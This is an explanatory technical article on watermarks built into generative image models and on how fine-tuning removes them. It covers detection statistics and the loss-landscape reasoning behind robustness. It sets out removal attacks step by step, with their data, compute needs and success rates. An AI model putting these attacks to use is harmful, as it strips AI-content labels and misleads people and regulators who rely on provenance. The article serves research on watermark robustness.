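# Removing watermarks from generative models by fine-tuning, and sharpness-aware training as a defence

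## How a generative model carries a watermark in its weights

A model watermark is a hidden signal that a developer trains into a generative model so that software can later recognise the model's output. Generative models are neural networks that produce pictures, text or sound. The signal is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. People can't see the signal in a marked picture, but a second network, the extractor, can read it from the picture as a string of bits. Developers want watermarks mainly to show that a picture came from an AI system, and sometimes to prove that a model someone else has is theirs.

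Fine-tuning, which means training a model further, changes its weights. People routinely fine-tune open models they have downloaded to teach them a style or a subject, and this may remove the watermark, whether or not anyone intends it to. With sharpness-aware training, the developer tries to prevent this in advance by looking for weights that can change somewhat without making the watermark unreadable.

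### Why the mark has to sit in the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a watermark to each finished picture before sending it out. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, describe this as the industry's preferred method, since a separate marking program works with any generator. Other schemes, such as Tree-Ring, act before the picture is generated. Tree-Ring puts circular patterns in the random noise from which the model starts, and the detector later runs the generation backwards to check for them.

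Both arrangements rely on whoever runs the model to perform an extra step. The company can do this on its own servers, but after an open release or a leak, anyone can run the model and skip the step. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the original open release of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a stamping step that a user could switch off by commenting out one line of source code. Marks planted in the starting noise can also be avoided, according to *OmniMark* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2025), because a user with the weights can start from ordinary noise instead. If the weights themselves produce the mark, a user can remove it only by changing the model or altering its pictures afterwards.

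Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to meeting the requirement, encourages model suppliers to watermark at the model level so that firms building products on those models can comply more easily.

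### From noise to picture

Much of the research on these marks uses latent diffusion models, the design behind Stable Diffusion. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an encoder that compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and an image decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. At a compression factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The compression drops fine detail that the eye would not notice. A third network, the denoiser, learns to remove noise from latents. To make a new picture, the program fills a latent with random noise, runs the denoiser over it many times, guided by a text prompt, and passes the result through the image decoder once. The encoder is used in training and in editing existing pictures, but not in generating pictures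 from text.

The image decoder, a small part of the whole model, produces every final picture. It has to fill in fine detail that the latent lacks, which presumably lets it add a faint signal to that detail.

### Stable Signature, step by step

Stable Signature, introduced by Fernandez and colleagues, makes the image decoder embed the same 48-bit string in every image it produces. The method is a baseline for later ones, including OmniMark.

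The work begins with the extractor, and at this stage there is no diffusion model involved. Two small networks train together on ordinary photographs, following an earlier design known as HiDDeN. One of them, the embedder, takes a photograph and a random 48-bit message and produces a faint overlay, which the training program scales down and adds to the photograph. The program then damages the marked picture at random by cropping, resizing or JPEG compression, and feeds it to the extractor. The extractor outputs 48 numbers; a positive number counts as a 1, a negative number as a 0. Training pushes down the watermark loss, a binary cross-entropy:

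L_w = −Σ [ m_i · log σ(m′_i) + (1 − m_i) · log(1 − σ(m′_i)) ]

Here m_i is the i-th bit of the message, m′_i is the extractor's i-th output, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is low when every output lies well on the correct side of zero. Training takes about a day on eight graphics processors, after which the researchers discard the embedder and keep the extractor.

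On unmarked pictures, the extractor's raw outputs were biased towards particular values and correlated with one another, which would invalidate the verifier's statistical test. To correct this, Fernandez and colleagues ran the extractor on 10,000 unmarked pictures, computed the mean and covariance of its outputs, and appended a fixed linear layer that whitens them by subtracting the mean and removing the correlations.

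Now the owner draws the string m once, freezes the extractor, and fine-tunes the image decoder. For each training picture x, the program does the following:

1. The encoder compresses x into a latent z.
2. The image decoder in training rebuilds a picture x′ from z, while an untouched copy of the original decoder rebuilds its own version from the same z.
3. The frozen extractor reads 48 outputs from x′, and L_w compares them with m.
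4. A perceptual loss, L_i, measures how visibly the two rebuilt pictures differ.
5. The program computes the gradient of L = L_w + λ·L_i, carries it back through the extractor, and adjusts the image decoder's weights and no others.

This second phase lasts 100 iterations of four pictures each and takes about a minute on a single processor. The denoiser is unchanged, so it produces the same latents as before, and the new decoder turns each one into a picture that carries m. A larger λ keeps pictures closer to the original model's but makes the string harder to read after edits.

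Researchers score the result by bit accuracy, the share of watermark bits that the extractor reads correctly. Guessing gives 50%. Stable Signature reached 99% on unaltered pictures, 95% on pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, and 88% after fairly heavy JPEG compression. The second phase includes no cropping or compression, so this robustness comes from the extractor. A smaller experiment with 16-bit messages supports this. On compressed pictures, an extractor trained without JPEG compression scored 50%, while one trained with it scored 90%.

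A watermark that survives edits to the images may not survive edits to the weights. The optimiser finds weights where L is low, but no term in L depends on how L_w behaves at nearby weights, so L_w may be high there.

Rebuffi and colleagues have since changed parts of this recipe. They train the image decoder for 10,000 steps to reproduce pictures that a separate embedder has already marked, with the extractor's loss as a second term. They can also train the mark into the denoiser, or into a model that builds an image from a sequence of discrete tokens.

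### What the mark costs in picture quality

Every result in this field needs a measure of image quality alongside bit accuracy, because it is easy to remove a watermark by ruining the model, or to embed a strong one by degrading the images it generates.

Some measures compare two pictures made from the same prompt and starting noise, one by the marked model and one by the unmarked model. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is −10·log₁₀ of the mean squared pixel difference, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. A higher PSNR means the pictures are closer, and at 30 decibels the typical pixel is off by about 3% of the full range. SSIM compares local structure, such as edges and contrast, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS measures the distance between the pictures in the internal features of an image-recognition network, so a lower value means they are closer.

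Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole collections. A program feeds thousands of generated pictures, and a reference set of real ones, through a recognition network, summarises each collection's features by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower score is better, but the absolute number means little outside the experiment that produced it. In the OmniMark tests, the same unmarked version of Stable Diffusion scored 26.7 with captions and pictures from one dataset and 33.9 with another, so the useful measure is how much the watermark changes the score. A separate score, CLIP, measures how well a picture fits its prompt.

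PSNR and FID can give conflicting results, which matters for judging these methods. Stable Signature's pictures averaged 30 decibels against the original model's, which watermarking engineers would consider low, yet the FID was 0.3 better than without the mark. Rebuffi and colleagues found something similar when they compared marking finished pictures with marking latents. PSNR fell from 43.5 to 31.1 decibels, while FID went from 10.84 to 11.42, against 10.66 for no mark at all. They call PSNR misleading here, which seems right for generated pictures, because nobody outside the laboratory has the unmarked version to compare with, and a picture can differ from that version without looking worse. FID can also mislead, because it averages over thousands of pictures and an ugly artefact in a few of them may hardly move it.

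### Three places to read a watermark

Stable Signature's string can be read from any picture the model makes. Researchers call such watermarks box-free because they can be read from a picture found on a social network, for example, without access to the model's weights or the ability to query it.

To add a black-box mark, the owner trains the model to give a particular response to a few secret inputs. To test a suspect service, the owner sends it those inputs and checks the answers. Most such schemes can only confirm or rule out one known mark, so they cannot carry a message. Each check also reveals the secret inputs to the service.

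White-box watermarks are stored in the statistics of the weights. Uchida and colleagues published the first such scheme in 2017. It adds a term to the training loss that adjusts the weights until multiplying them by a secret matrix yields the owner's bits. Reading the mark requires access to the suspect's weights, which someone who stole the model is unlikely to provide.

Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, reviewed all three sorts of mark for generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator. They judged that black-box and white-box marks had held up well when attackers modified the model, but that existing box-free marks were too fragile for practical use. They tried to make box-free marks more robust. Box-free marks are also the sort that can label a picture of unknown origin as artificial, which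 is the use the law is meant to address.

### Owner, holder and verifier

Three parties appear in nearly all of this work, and most claims about security depend on what each of them knows.

The owner trains the watermark into the model's weights. They have the unmarked weights, the marked weights, the string and the extractor, but release only the marked weights.

The holder has white-box access to the marked weights, meaning they can run, edit and further train them, but they do not have the extractor. Without it, a holder who wants to erase the mark cannot check directly whether an attempt has worked. Papers make different assumptions about whether the holder is aware of the watermark. In OmniMark, where every customer receives a copy with a personal string, the users do not know that a string exists. In the 2023 work on adversarial networks, the holder may be a thief who expects a watermark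 and tries to remove it. The second assumption is safer for a public model, because companies that sign the European code commit to offering a detection tool, in most cases to the general public, which makes the mark's existence public.

The verifier has a suspicious picture, the owner's string and the use of the extractor, but not the suspect model's weights. Fei and colleagues, in their work on adversarial networks, assume that the verifier has a single picture and neither knows nor chooses the prompt or input behind it. The verifier may be the owner or a third party. The owner has to trust a third party, because anyone who holds the extractor can adjust a picture until the string disappears, or forge the string into an innocent photograph. Under the European code, a signatory may offer detection as a cloud service, so that members of the public receive a verdict without holding the extractor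 themselves.

### Deciding whether a picture is marked

The extractor outputs a bit string for every picture, marked or not. The verifier counts how many bits agree with the owner's string and declares the picture marked if the count reaches a threshold T. The threshold must be high enough that an unmarked picture almost never reaches it by chance.

On an unmarked picture each bit should agree with the owner's string half the time, independently of the others, like the toss of a fair coin. The number of agreements among n bits then follows a binomial distribution, and the false-positive rate, the probability that the verifier declares an unmarked picture marked, is

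FPR(T) = [ C(n,T) + C(n,T+1) + … + C(n,n) ] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n.

If a watermark has 48 bits and detection requires at least 42 to match, a string passes when it differs from the owner's in six places or fewer. Of the 2⁴⁸ possible strings (about 281 trillion), 14,196,869 pass. That is 5 in 100 million, the false-positive rate that Fei and colleagues use in the OmniMark tests. At that rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 50 of them. Fernandez and colleagues compare this with passive detection, which looks for accidental traces of AI in unmarked images. The best passive method they knew of would wrongly flag ten million pictures on such a platform and catch only half of the generated ones.

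This far out in the tail, changing the rule from "more than 41" to "at least 41" raises the false-positive rate sixfold, to about 3 in 10 million, and papers do not always use the two rules consistently. Giving each customer a different string also multiplies the rate by roughly the number of customers, because the owner must make one comparison for each. Fernandez and colleagues raised the threshold from 41 to 44 to keep the rate under one in a million with a thousand users.

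The formula depends on the coin-toss assumption, which is why the whitening step matters. If the 48 outputs on unmarked pictures all flipped together, an ordinary photograph might match the whole string half the time, and the formula would be wrong by a factor of millions. Whitening removes correlation between the outputs but does not guarantee independence, so the formula remains an approximation. Fernandez and colleagues checked it by experiment and found that it held. Even so, researchers calculate a rate of one in a billion from the formula rather than measuring it directly.

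The threshold T also determines how much damage a watermark can take. If the extractor reads each bit of a marked picture correctly with probability p, the number of matches again follows a binomial distribution, with mean p·n, and the chance of reaching T drops steeply as p falls. Fei and colleagues (2023) calculated that, for their 100-bit marks, a false-positive rate of one in a million requires at least 74 matches. At that threshold, the extractor needs a bit accuracy of 89% to miss no more than one marked picture in 100,000, and 90% to miss no more than one in a million.

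Those are strict targets. The same formula gives the share of marked pictures that the verifier would still catch at lower accuracies:

| Bit accuracy | 48 bits, at least 42 matches | 100 bits, at least 74 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 13% | 94% |
| 70% | 0.4% | 22% |
| 60% | 0.003% | 0.2% |

An attacker therefore does not need to push bit accuracy down to 50%, the level of pure chance. At 70%, the verifier misses a 48-bit mark in 249 out of 250 pictures, even though that figure in a results table suggests the mark has partly survived. Longer strings tolerate more errors, provided that the model can carry them as reliably.

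Average bit accuracy also slightly overstates how reliably the watermark is detected. For pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, Stable Signature's 95% bit accuracy would imply about 91% detection at a false-positive rate of one in a billion, but Fernandez and colleagues measured 84%. This is probably because the errors are concentrated in pictures with large uniform areas, which offer few places to hide a signal, while the extractor reads textured pictures almost perfectly.

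A verifier with many pictures from one source can work with a much weaker mark. At 70% accuracy, a thousand pictures should yield about four detections, compared with 0.00005 expected by chance. A mark too weak to identify a single image on a social network can therefore still be strong enough to show that a particular online service runs the owner's model.

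## How fine-tuning erases the watermark

Stable Signature's image decoder learns to embed its string because the training loss includes L_w. Anyone who trains the model further uses a loss without L_w, because computing L_w requires the owner's extractor and string. The new loss therefore doesn't penalise a weight change for making the string harder to read. Whether the string fades depends on which weights the new training changes and what kind of picture the new loss favours.

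Some people who have the model erase the watermark by accident while adapting the model to a style or subject. Others do it on purpose, most simply by training the model on pictures that never carried the watermark. Researchers have also built a substitute for the missing extractor and trained the model against it, but this takes more work and has not clearly done better.

### Erasure by accident

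People often adapt open image generators with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices to add to them. To simulate a user doing this, Rebuffi and colleagues adapted two generators to 50 unmarked photographs from a single category. One was a diffusion model and the other builds the picture from tokens. Both had a watermark trained into the generator itself rather than the image decoder. With small weight updates, bit accuracy after 2,500 steps was 82% for the diffusion model and 76% for the token model. With updates ten times larger, it fell to 70% and 65%.

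This training did not target the watermark, and its 50 pictures are about as many as a hobbyist might collect. At 70% bit accuracy, a 48-bit watermark already goes undetected in almost every picture.

Whether the mark survives depends on where the owner put it. LoRA training of this kind doesn't change the image decoder, so a mark there, such as Stable Signature's, survives. Rebuffi and colleagues count the loss of the mark during fine-tuning as a limitation of marking the generator instead. An owner who worries mainly about careless users therefore has a good reason to mark the image decoder, though this gives no protection against someone who trains the decoder too.

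Fine-tuning all of a model's weights can erase its watermark, even when the training images are the ones it originally learned from. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023) watermarked a model by training its denoiser, alongside its normal task, to turn noise into an icon of an apple whenever a secret pattern was mixed into the input. The owner checks a suspect model by mixing in the pattern and comparing the result with the icon. This check requires access to the suspect model's weights.

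Peng and colleagues then trained every layer of the marked model further on samples from its own training set. The icon no longer passed the test once this training had used a fifth as much data as the embedding. When they averaged only the samples that still closely resembled the icon, the mark lasted until the training had used half as much data as the embedding. Because this second measure excludes the failures, it shows only that some samples survived. They suggest catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning from data that no longer exercises it. They ran this training as an attack, but a customer who simply continued training the model would do much the same thing. Language models can also lose their marks this way. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), detection of one text watermark fell to between 17% and 19% after 1,000 steps on ordinary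 web text.

### Why clean pictures are enough

Someone who wants to remove Stable Signature's watermark has to change the image decoder, and can do this by fine-tuning it on ordinary photographs. The encoder converts each photograph x into a latent z, and fine-tuning adjusts the decoder to turn z back into x. This is close to how the decoder was trained before it had a watermark.

To see why the mark disappears, write the marked image decoder's output as D₀(z) + δ(z). Here D₀(z) is the picture that the original image decoder would have produced, and δ(z) is the faint pattern that the extractor reads. The squared pixel error against the photograph is

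‖D₀(z) + δ(z) − x‖² = ‖D₀(z) − x‖² + 2⟨D₀(z) − x, δ(z)⟩ + ‖δ(z)‖².

The first term is the error that the original image decoder already made, because the latent lacks some of the photograph's detail. The middle term should average roughly zero over many photographs. If it did not, adding or subtracting a little of the pattern would have made the original decoder more accurate, and its original training would probably have made that change. Fine-tuning can reduce the last term, ‖δ(z)‖², only by shrinking the pattern.

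The argument is approximate, since developers do not train image decoders on squared error alone, but it explains why a holder needs so little information. The holder doesn't need the string or the extractor, or even to know that a watermark exists, because the photographs don't contain the pattern and so the pattern counts as error.

Fine-tuning can defeat the watermark without erasing the pattern completely. The pattern is weak to begin with, so the model's holder only has to disturb it until the extractor misreads too many bits to reach the detection threshold. The more steeply L_w rises around the weights, the less they have to move for this to happen.

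### Model purification

Fernandez and colleagues tried this attack on their own watermark and called it model purification. They dropped L_w from the loss, trained the image decoder to reproduce photographs with minimal mean squared error, and checked the result at intervals up to 1,600 steps. They found it difficult to lower bit accuracy much without degrading the images, because artefacts began to appear during training.

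Much of the damage to image quality comes from the squared-error loss used in fine-tuning. A latent is a grid of numbers that fits many slightly different arrangements of hair or grass. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all those arrangements. Averaging sharp textures blurs them, so this loss removes fine detail along with the watermark.

Fernandez and colleagues had also seen this blurring when they compared losses for embedding the watermark. Mean squared error gave blurry pictures in which artefacts appeared more easily, even though PSNR was higher. Watson-VGG, a perceptual loss that compares pictures by features that matter to human vision, gave the most pleasing pictures. They embedded the watermark with Watson-VGG but reported its removal with mean squared error, so the experiment was weaker evidence about the watermark's strength than it seemed.

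### Removing the mark without the blur

A year later, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, repeated the attack with a better loss. They took Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a 48-bit Stable Signature mark and trained its image decoder on 4,000 clean pictures to minimise

pixel error + λ · perceptual loss + μ · adversarial loss.

The perceptual loss compares the rebuilt picture with the photograph much as LPIPS does. For the adversarial loss, another network learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real photographs, and the image decoder learns to make pictures that this network classifies as real. Blurry pictures are easy to recognise as rebuilt, so this loss pushes the image decoder towards sharp detail.

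The pixel term seems to account for most of the removal. When Hu and colleagues raised λ, giving the perceptual loss more weight, the attack became less effective. That makes sense, because a perceptual loss gives little penalty to differences that people don't notice, such as a good watermark. A moderate λ improved picture quality, but a very high one made it slightly worse again. Raising μ, the weight on the adversarial loss, eventually weakened the removal when the holder had the encoder, but helped both removal and quality when the holder did not.

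The researchers ran the attack with clean pictures from three public collections, ImageNet, MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested each resulting model on pictures generated from 100 text prompts. In every case, more than 94% of the pictures evaded detection, bit accuracy fell below 66%, and FID stayed under 27.5. The owner had embedded the mark using MS-COCO, so the results with the other two collections show that someone who holds the model can remove the mark without the owner's data. Model purification did worse in the same tests. When given the encoder, it left the string more readable than the new attack did, and its FID was much higher.

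The paper misdefines the evasion rate as the share of pictures that the detector flags as watermarked. It should clearly be the share that the detector does not flag, since otherwise 94% would mean that the attack failed. The other numbers support this reading. The detector flags a picture if more than 77% of the bits match or fewer than 23% do, because an attack that flipped nearly every bit would leave a trace as clear as the original string. By the binomial formula, an extractor that reads 66% of the bits correctly should miss roughly 95% of pictures under that rule, which is close to the reported 94%. The target false-positive rate of one in 10,000 is lenient, so a stricter verifier would miss even more.

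The evidence on picture quality is weaker. Hu and colleagues measured FID against the marked model's output for the same prompts and random seeds, so their figures aren't comparable with scores against real photographs. They also used only 100 pictures, which is very few for a score that estimates the covariances of about two thousand features. PSNR is more informative here, and it suggests that removing the mark changed the pictures about as much as adding it did. The attacked pictures averaged 29.5 decibels against the marked ones, and Stable Signature's marked pictures average 30 against the original model's.

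Hu and colleagues also compared their attack with methods that alter one finished picture at a time, setting each to reach a similar bit accuracy:

| Method | FID | PSNR (decibels) | Preparation | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 61.5 | 28.6 | none | 0.04 seconds |
| Optimising each picture against the owner's extractor | 5.8 | 38.9 | none | 651 seconds |
| Fine-tuned image decoder, encoder available | 18.2 | 29.5 | 14 minutes | none |
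| Fine-tuned image decoder, no encoder | 25.7 | 29.4 | 8,778 minutes | none |

Optimising each marked picture changes it least, but requires the owner's extractor and takes nearly 11 minutes per picture. Fine-tuning the model with the encoder takes less time than optimising two pictures, and afterwards nothing the model generates has a readable watermark.

### What the holder must have

The holder needs the marked image decoder, the encoder, a few thousand ordinary photographs and one graphics processor for the 14-minute version. Hu and colleagues do not fine-tune the denoiser, which saves much computing because the denoiser has about ten times as many weights as the image decoder.

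An owner might keep the encoder private, because generating pictures from text doesn't use it. The holder then has photographs but not their latents. Hu and colleagues therefore searched for the latents. For each photograph, their program starts from random numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent until the marked image decoder produces something close to the photograph, matching the pixels roughly at first and then the finer detail. The match can't be perfect, because the decoder adds its pattern to whatever it produces. Part of the remaining difference is therefore the watermark, and the fine-tuning that follows removes it.

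The search accounts for most of the 8,778 minutes (about six days on one processor). The program can search for many latents at once, so four processors cut the total to about a day and a half. Withholding the encoder multiplies the computing time by about 600 and also prevents honest users from editing pictures, but anyone with a few good graphics cards can still remove the watermark.

If the original, unmarked image decoder is available, the holder does not have to train anything, because that decoder still fits the denoiser and can replace the marked one. It can also remove the mark from finished pictures. Fernandez and colleagues passed marked pictures through several autoencoders, each an encoder followed by an image decoder. Most of them had to degrade a picture below 26 decibels to bring bit accuracy near chance, but the generator's own original autoencoder erased the mark at more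 than 29. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites this as an easy way to remove Stable Signature.

Fernandez and colleagues call it a strong assumption that someone with the marked model also has the unmarked original, because the owner need not distribute the original. That is fair for a new model, but not for Stable Diffusion, whose unmarked weights are already public. Fine-tuning attacks matter most where only the marked version is in circulation.

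### Reverse pivotal tuning

Searching for latent inputs and then retraining the generator had already worked on generative adversarial networks. *PTW* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) introduced a watermark for such networks and several attacks on it, the most effective of which was reverse pivotal tuning. The attacker has the generator's weights and a small set of real photographs of the kind the generator imitates. For each photograph, the attacker searches for the input that makes the generator produce the most similar picture. The attacker then holds those inputs fixed and trains the generator with a perceptual loss until its outputs match the photographs more closely.

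Lukas and Kerschbaum score a watermark by how many bits the extractor reads correctly beyond what guessing would give. They count the watermark as removed when the probability of matching at least that many bits by chance is above one in 20. On the image generator StyleGAN2, fine-tuning with 200 photographs, less than 0.3% of the training set, cut the score from 43 bits to 5. FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from 5.40 to 5.47 on StyleGAN2, from 6.61 to 6.65 on the newer StyleGAN3, and from 2.67 to 3.52 on StyleGAN-XL. They computed these FID scores from 50,000 generated pictures, so the scores are much more reliable than those for the Stable Diffusion attack.

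The number of photographs limited the attacker more than anything else. With only 50, the attacker still removed the watermark, but FID rose to 8.07 on StyleGAN2 and above 14 on the other two models. A network that generates only faces is an easier target than Stable Diffusion because 200 portraits cover much of the network's range. An attacker probably needs more varied images for a general model, but 4,000 pictures are easy to get from a public collection.

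Because of these results, designers now have to show how well their watermarks survive fine-tuning. *Stable Signature is Unstable* left a robust watermark for open models as an open problem, and several newer proposals include a fine-tuning test. For example, *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a way to give each copy of a model its own string. It tests this method against further training without the fingerprint loss, for various numbers of steps, and against pruning, compression and added noise.

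A test of this kind measures robustness only against the attack it uses. *FedOT* (2026) describes a watermark for diffusion models that several parties train together, and it reports fine-tuning the marked components on clean data for 300 passes through the data. FID rose from below 22 to above 26 in all three variants of the method. The paper concludes that removing the mark inevitably harms the images and that the method is therefore robust. Stable Signature seemed robust on similar grounds until someone changed the loss used in the attack. The rise in FID after such long training shows that this attack damages the images, but a better-designed attack might damage them less. Some attackers would also accept this loss of quality.

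### Training against a substitute extractor

A holder could instead try to overwrite the string. If they had the owner's extractor, they could simply fine-tune the model as the owner did, but with a different string. Without it, they can train their own extractor on public photographs and hope that it responds to similar patterns. Writing a new string destroys the old one if both extractors respond to the same patterns, but can leave the old one readable if the patterns are entirely different.

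Lukas and Kerschbaum tried this on generative adversarial networks, calling it overwriting. It removed the watermark but reduced image quality more than reverse pivotal tuning did, raising FID from 5.40 to 8.34 on StyleGAN2 and from 2.67 to 8.83 on StyleGAN-XL. They add that the attacker has to know or guess what kind of watermark the owner used, and that a wrong guess could reduce quality further.

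Wu, Li and Ni (2024), in *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to Stable Diffusion. Their attacker has the generator's weights, about 500 pictures for fine-tuning, and the data and computing power to train a substitute extractor, but doesn't know the design of the owner's extractor or the length of the string. In the main test, the substitute had the same design and depth as the real extractor, and the new string was 48 bits long, like the old one. Bit accuracy fell to 67.9%. A substitute with a quite different design, based on the image-recognition network ResNet, lowered it to 65.8%.

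Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When There Is No Decoder*, developed the attack further and concluded that it works only when the substitute is about as deep as the real extractor, which had eight layers. Their results only partly support this. Shallow substitutes clearly worked poorly, leaving bit accuracy at 89% with a depth of four and 79% with a depth of six. But a depth of ten reduced bit accuracy to 64%, lower than the matching depth did, and a depth of twelve reduced it to 74%, which is still within the range they count as success. The length of the new string had an erratic effect. Strings of 32 and 40 bits both reduced bit accuracy to about 65%, while strings of 36 bits left it at 85%. Each figure is an average over only ten random strings, and the jump suggests that results vary a lot between strings. The 47.9% in the paper's abstract does not come from these tests and seems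 to belong to a separate attack that blurs finished pictures.

These attacks could lower bit accuracy enough to hide the watermark, but they also reduced image quality. Across both papers, every fine-tuning run that brought bit accuracy below 70% had an FID above 41, and every run with an FID below 24 left bit accuracy above 72%. Wu and colleagues describe the loss of quality as unnoticeable, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

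They also tested whether the verifier could recover the string by making several slightly noisy copies of each picture and combining their readings. The best version raised bit accuracy from 74% to 83% when the attacker's string had 64 bits, but only from 68% to 69% when it had 48.

Neither paper reports the same fine-tuning without the substitute, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from writing a new string and how much from training without L_w, which can weaken a mark by itself. Hu and colleagues reached about the same bit accuracy with clean photographs alone, without guessing anything about the owner's extractor. Almost every holder has such photographs, and for them building a substitute seems to be wasted effort.

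## Why small weight changes are enough

Fine-tuning removed Stable Signature's mark in 14 minutes on one processor. Fei and colleagues found that two earlier box-free marks disappeared from the face generator StyleGAN2 after about 100 steps of further training on its original photographs. Such short training changes each weight very little, but this is enough to remove a mark because the watermark loss, L_w, can rise steeply close to the released weights.

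### Removal as movement

A model's d weights define a point θ in d-dimensional space. Fine-tuning moves the model to a new point θ + δ, where δ lists the change in every weight. The length of the move is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L_w has a value at every point, so it forms a landscape over this space. Fine-tuning on clean pictures does nothing to keep L_w low, which is why Fei and colleagues treat removal as a case of catastrophic forgetting.

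There is always an unmarked model with weights close to those of the watermarked one. Stable Signature embeds its string in only 100 iterations, so the original weights are at most 100 training steps from the released ones.

For a short move, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the new watermark loss:

L_w(θ + δ) ≈ L_w(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g contains the slope of L_w with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is a d-by-d table of second derivatives, which describe how those slopes change as the weights move. The term g·δ is the rise in L_w due to the slope at the starting weights, and ½ δᵀHδ is the rise due to the slope changing along the way. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance or faster, so it becomes unreliable for large weight changes.

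At a minimum of the loss, the gradient g is zero, so the effect of a small weight change on the loss depends mainly on the curvature. *PLATE* (2026), which is about training a model on new tasks without losing its performance on old ones, approximates g as zero for any well-trained model.

A watermarked model usually sits slightly up the side of the valley, because its owner minimises the sum of L_w and an image loss. The slopes of the two losses cancel where that sum is lowest, so any small step that lowers the image loss must raise L_w. Fine-tuning for picture quality alone starts with roughly such a step. The fine-tuner's image loss may differ from the owner's, but both are lower for pictures without the pattern.

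### A sharp valley and a flat one

Suppose a model has a single weight and L_w has two valleys. The sharp valley has a minimum loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, so moving the weight by δ from the minimum gives a loss of 50δ². The flat valley has a minimum loss of 0.05 and a curvature of 4, so the same move gives 0.05 + 2δ². Ordinary training minimises the loss at the current weights, so it favours the sharp valley. But after a move of 0.1, the loss is 0.5 in the sharp valley and 0.07 in the flat one. The flat valley has the lower loss for any move larger than about 0.03.

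The flat valley's higher minimum loss makes almost no difference to the owner. If L_w is the cross-entropy for one bit, a loss of 0.05 means that the extractor's output is about 3 on the correct side of zero. The extractor misreads the bit only when its output crosses zero, where the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The weights must move 0.12 to reach that point in the sharp valley and 0.57 in the flat one. Before the weights move, the extractor reads the bit correctly in both valleys, so testing bit accuracy on the released model doesn't show which valley it is in.

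Ordinary training does avoid extremely sharp valleys. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η overshoots and eventually leaves any valley whose curvature is above 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.001, that limit is 2,000, well above the curvature of this example's sharp valley.

Researchers who study how networks forget an earlier task use the same expansion. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) relates the rise in the first task's loss to the curvature around its minimum and the distance that later training moves the weights. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) tested this on language models fine-tuned on one task after another. Models forgot less when training on the first task had ended in a wide minimum, and a simple regression accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. The expansion also applies when the first task is carrying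 a watermark, because the mathematics does not depend on what the task is.

### Random moves and worst-case moves

We can change a model with millions of weights in many directions, and the curvature may be very different in each. The Hessian has d perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with its own curvature, called an eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is λ_max, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the trace, tr(H).

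A random move of length r spreads over all d directions. On average each receives 1/d of the squared length, so near a minimum the loss rises by about

r² · tr(H) / (2d).

If the whole move goes in the most curved direction, the loss rises by about

r² · λ_max / 2.

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, derive both formulas and call the two quantities average-direction and worst-direction sharpness. They also prove that minimising one can lead to a different minimum from minimising the other.

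A worst-case move can raise the loss far more than a random move of the same length. Take a model with a million weights, in which 100 of the special directions have a curvature of 100 and the rest are flat. The trace is 10,000, so the average curvature is 0.01. A worst-case move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, as in the sharp valley. A random move of the same length raises it by 0.00005 on average, and would have to be 100 times as long to raise it by 0.5. If every direction is equally curved, the two moves raise the loss equally, because then tr(H) = d · λ_max.

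An owner who adds random noise to the weights and finds the watermark intact has shown that it survives weight changes in an average direction. It could still be very fragile to changes in a few other directions.

### How far the weights have to move

Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, measured such distances in image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category. They used black-box watermarks, one of which makes the classifier label any picture bearing the word "TEST" as an aeroplane. They divided each distance by the length of the whole weight vector, so a relative distance of 0.1 means the weights moved by one-tenth of that length.

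Forty steps of fine-tuning on clean data moved the weights by 0.14. The classifier then mostly ignored the secret inputs but was still accurate on ordinary pictures. The researchers also moved the original weights in a straight line along the gradient of the watermark loss, the direction in which the loss initially rises fastest. This almost removed the watermark within a distance of 0.03. After each move, they used clean pictures to recalculate the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal signals, and this helped restore its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

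In the quadratic approximation, a direction that does the same damage in about a fifth of the distance has roughly 22 times the curvature. This estimate is rough because the moves are long for a second-order formula, and fine-tuning may have disabled the watermark before reaching 0.14. Gan and colleagues did not test a random direction.

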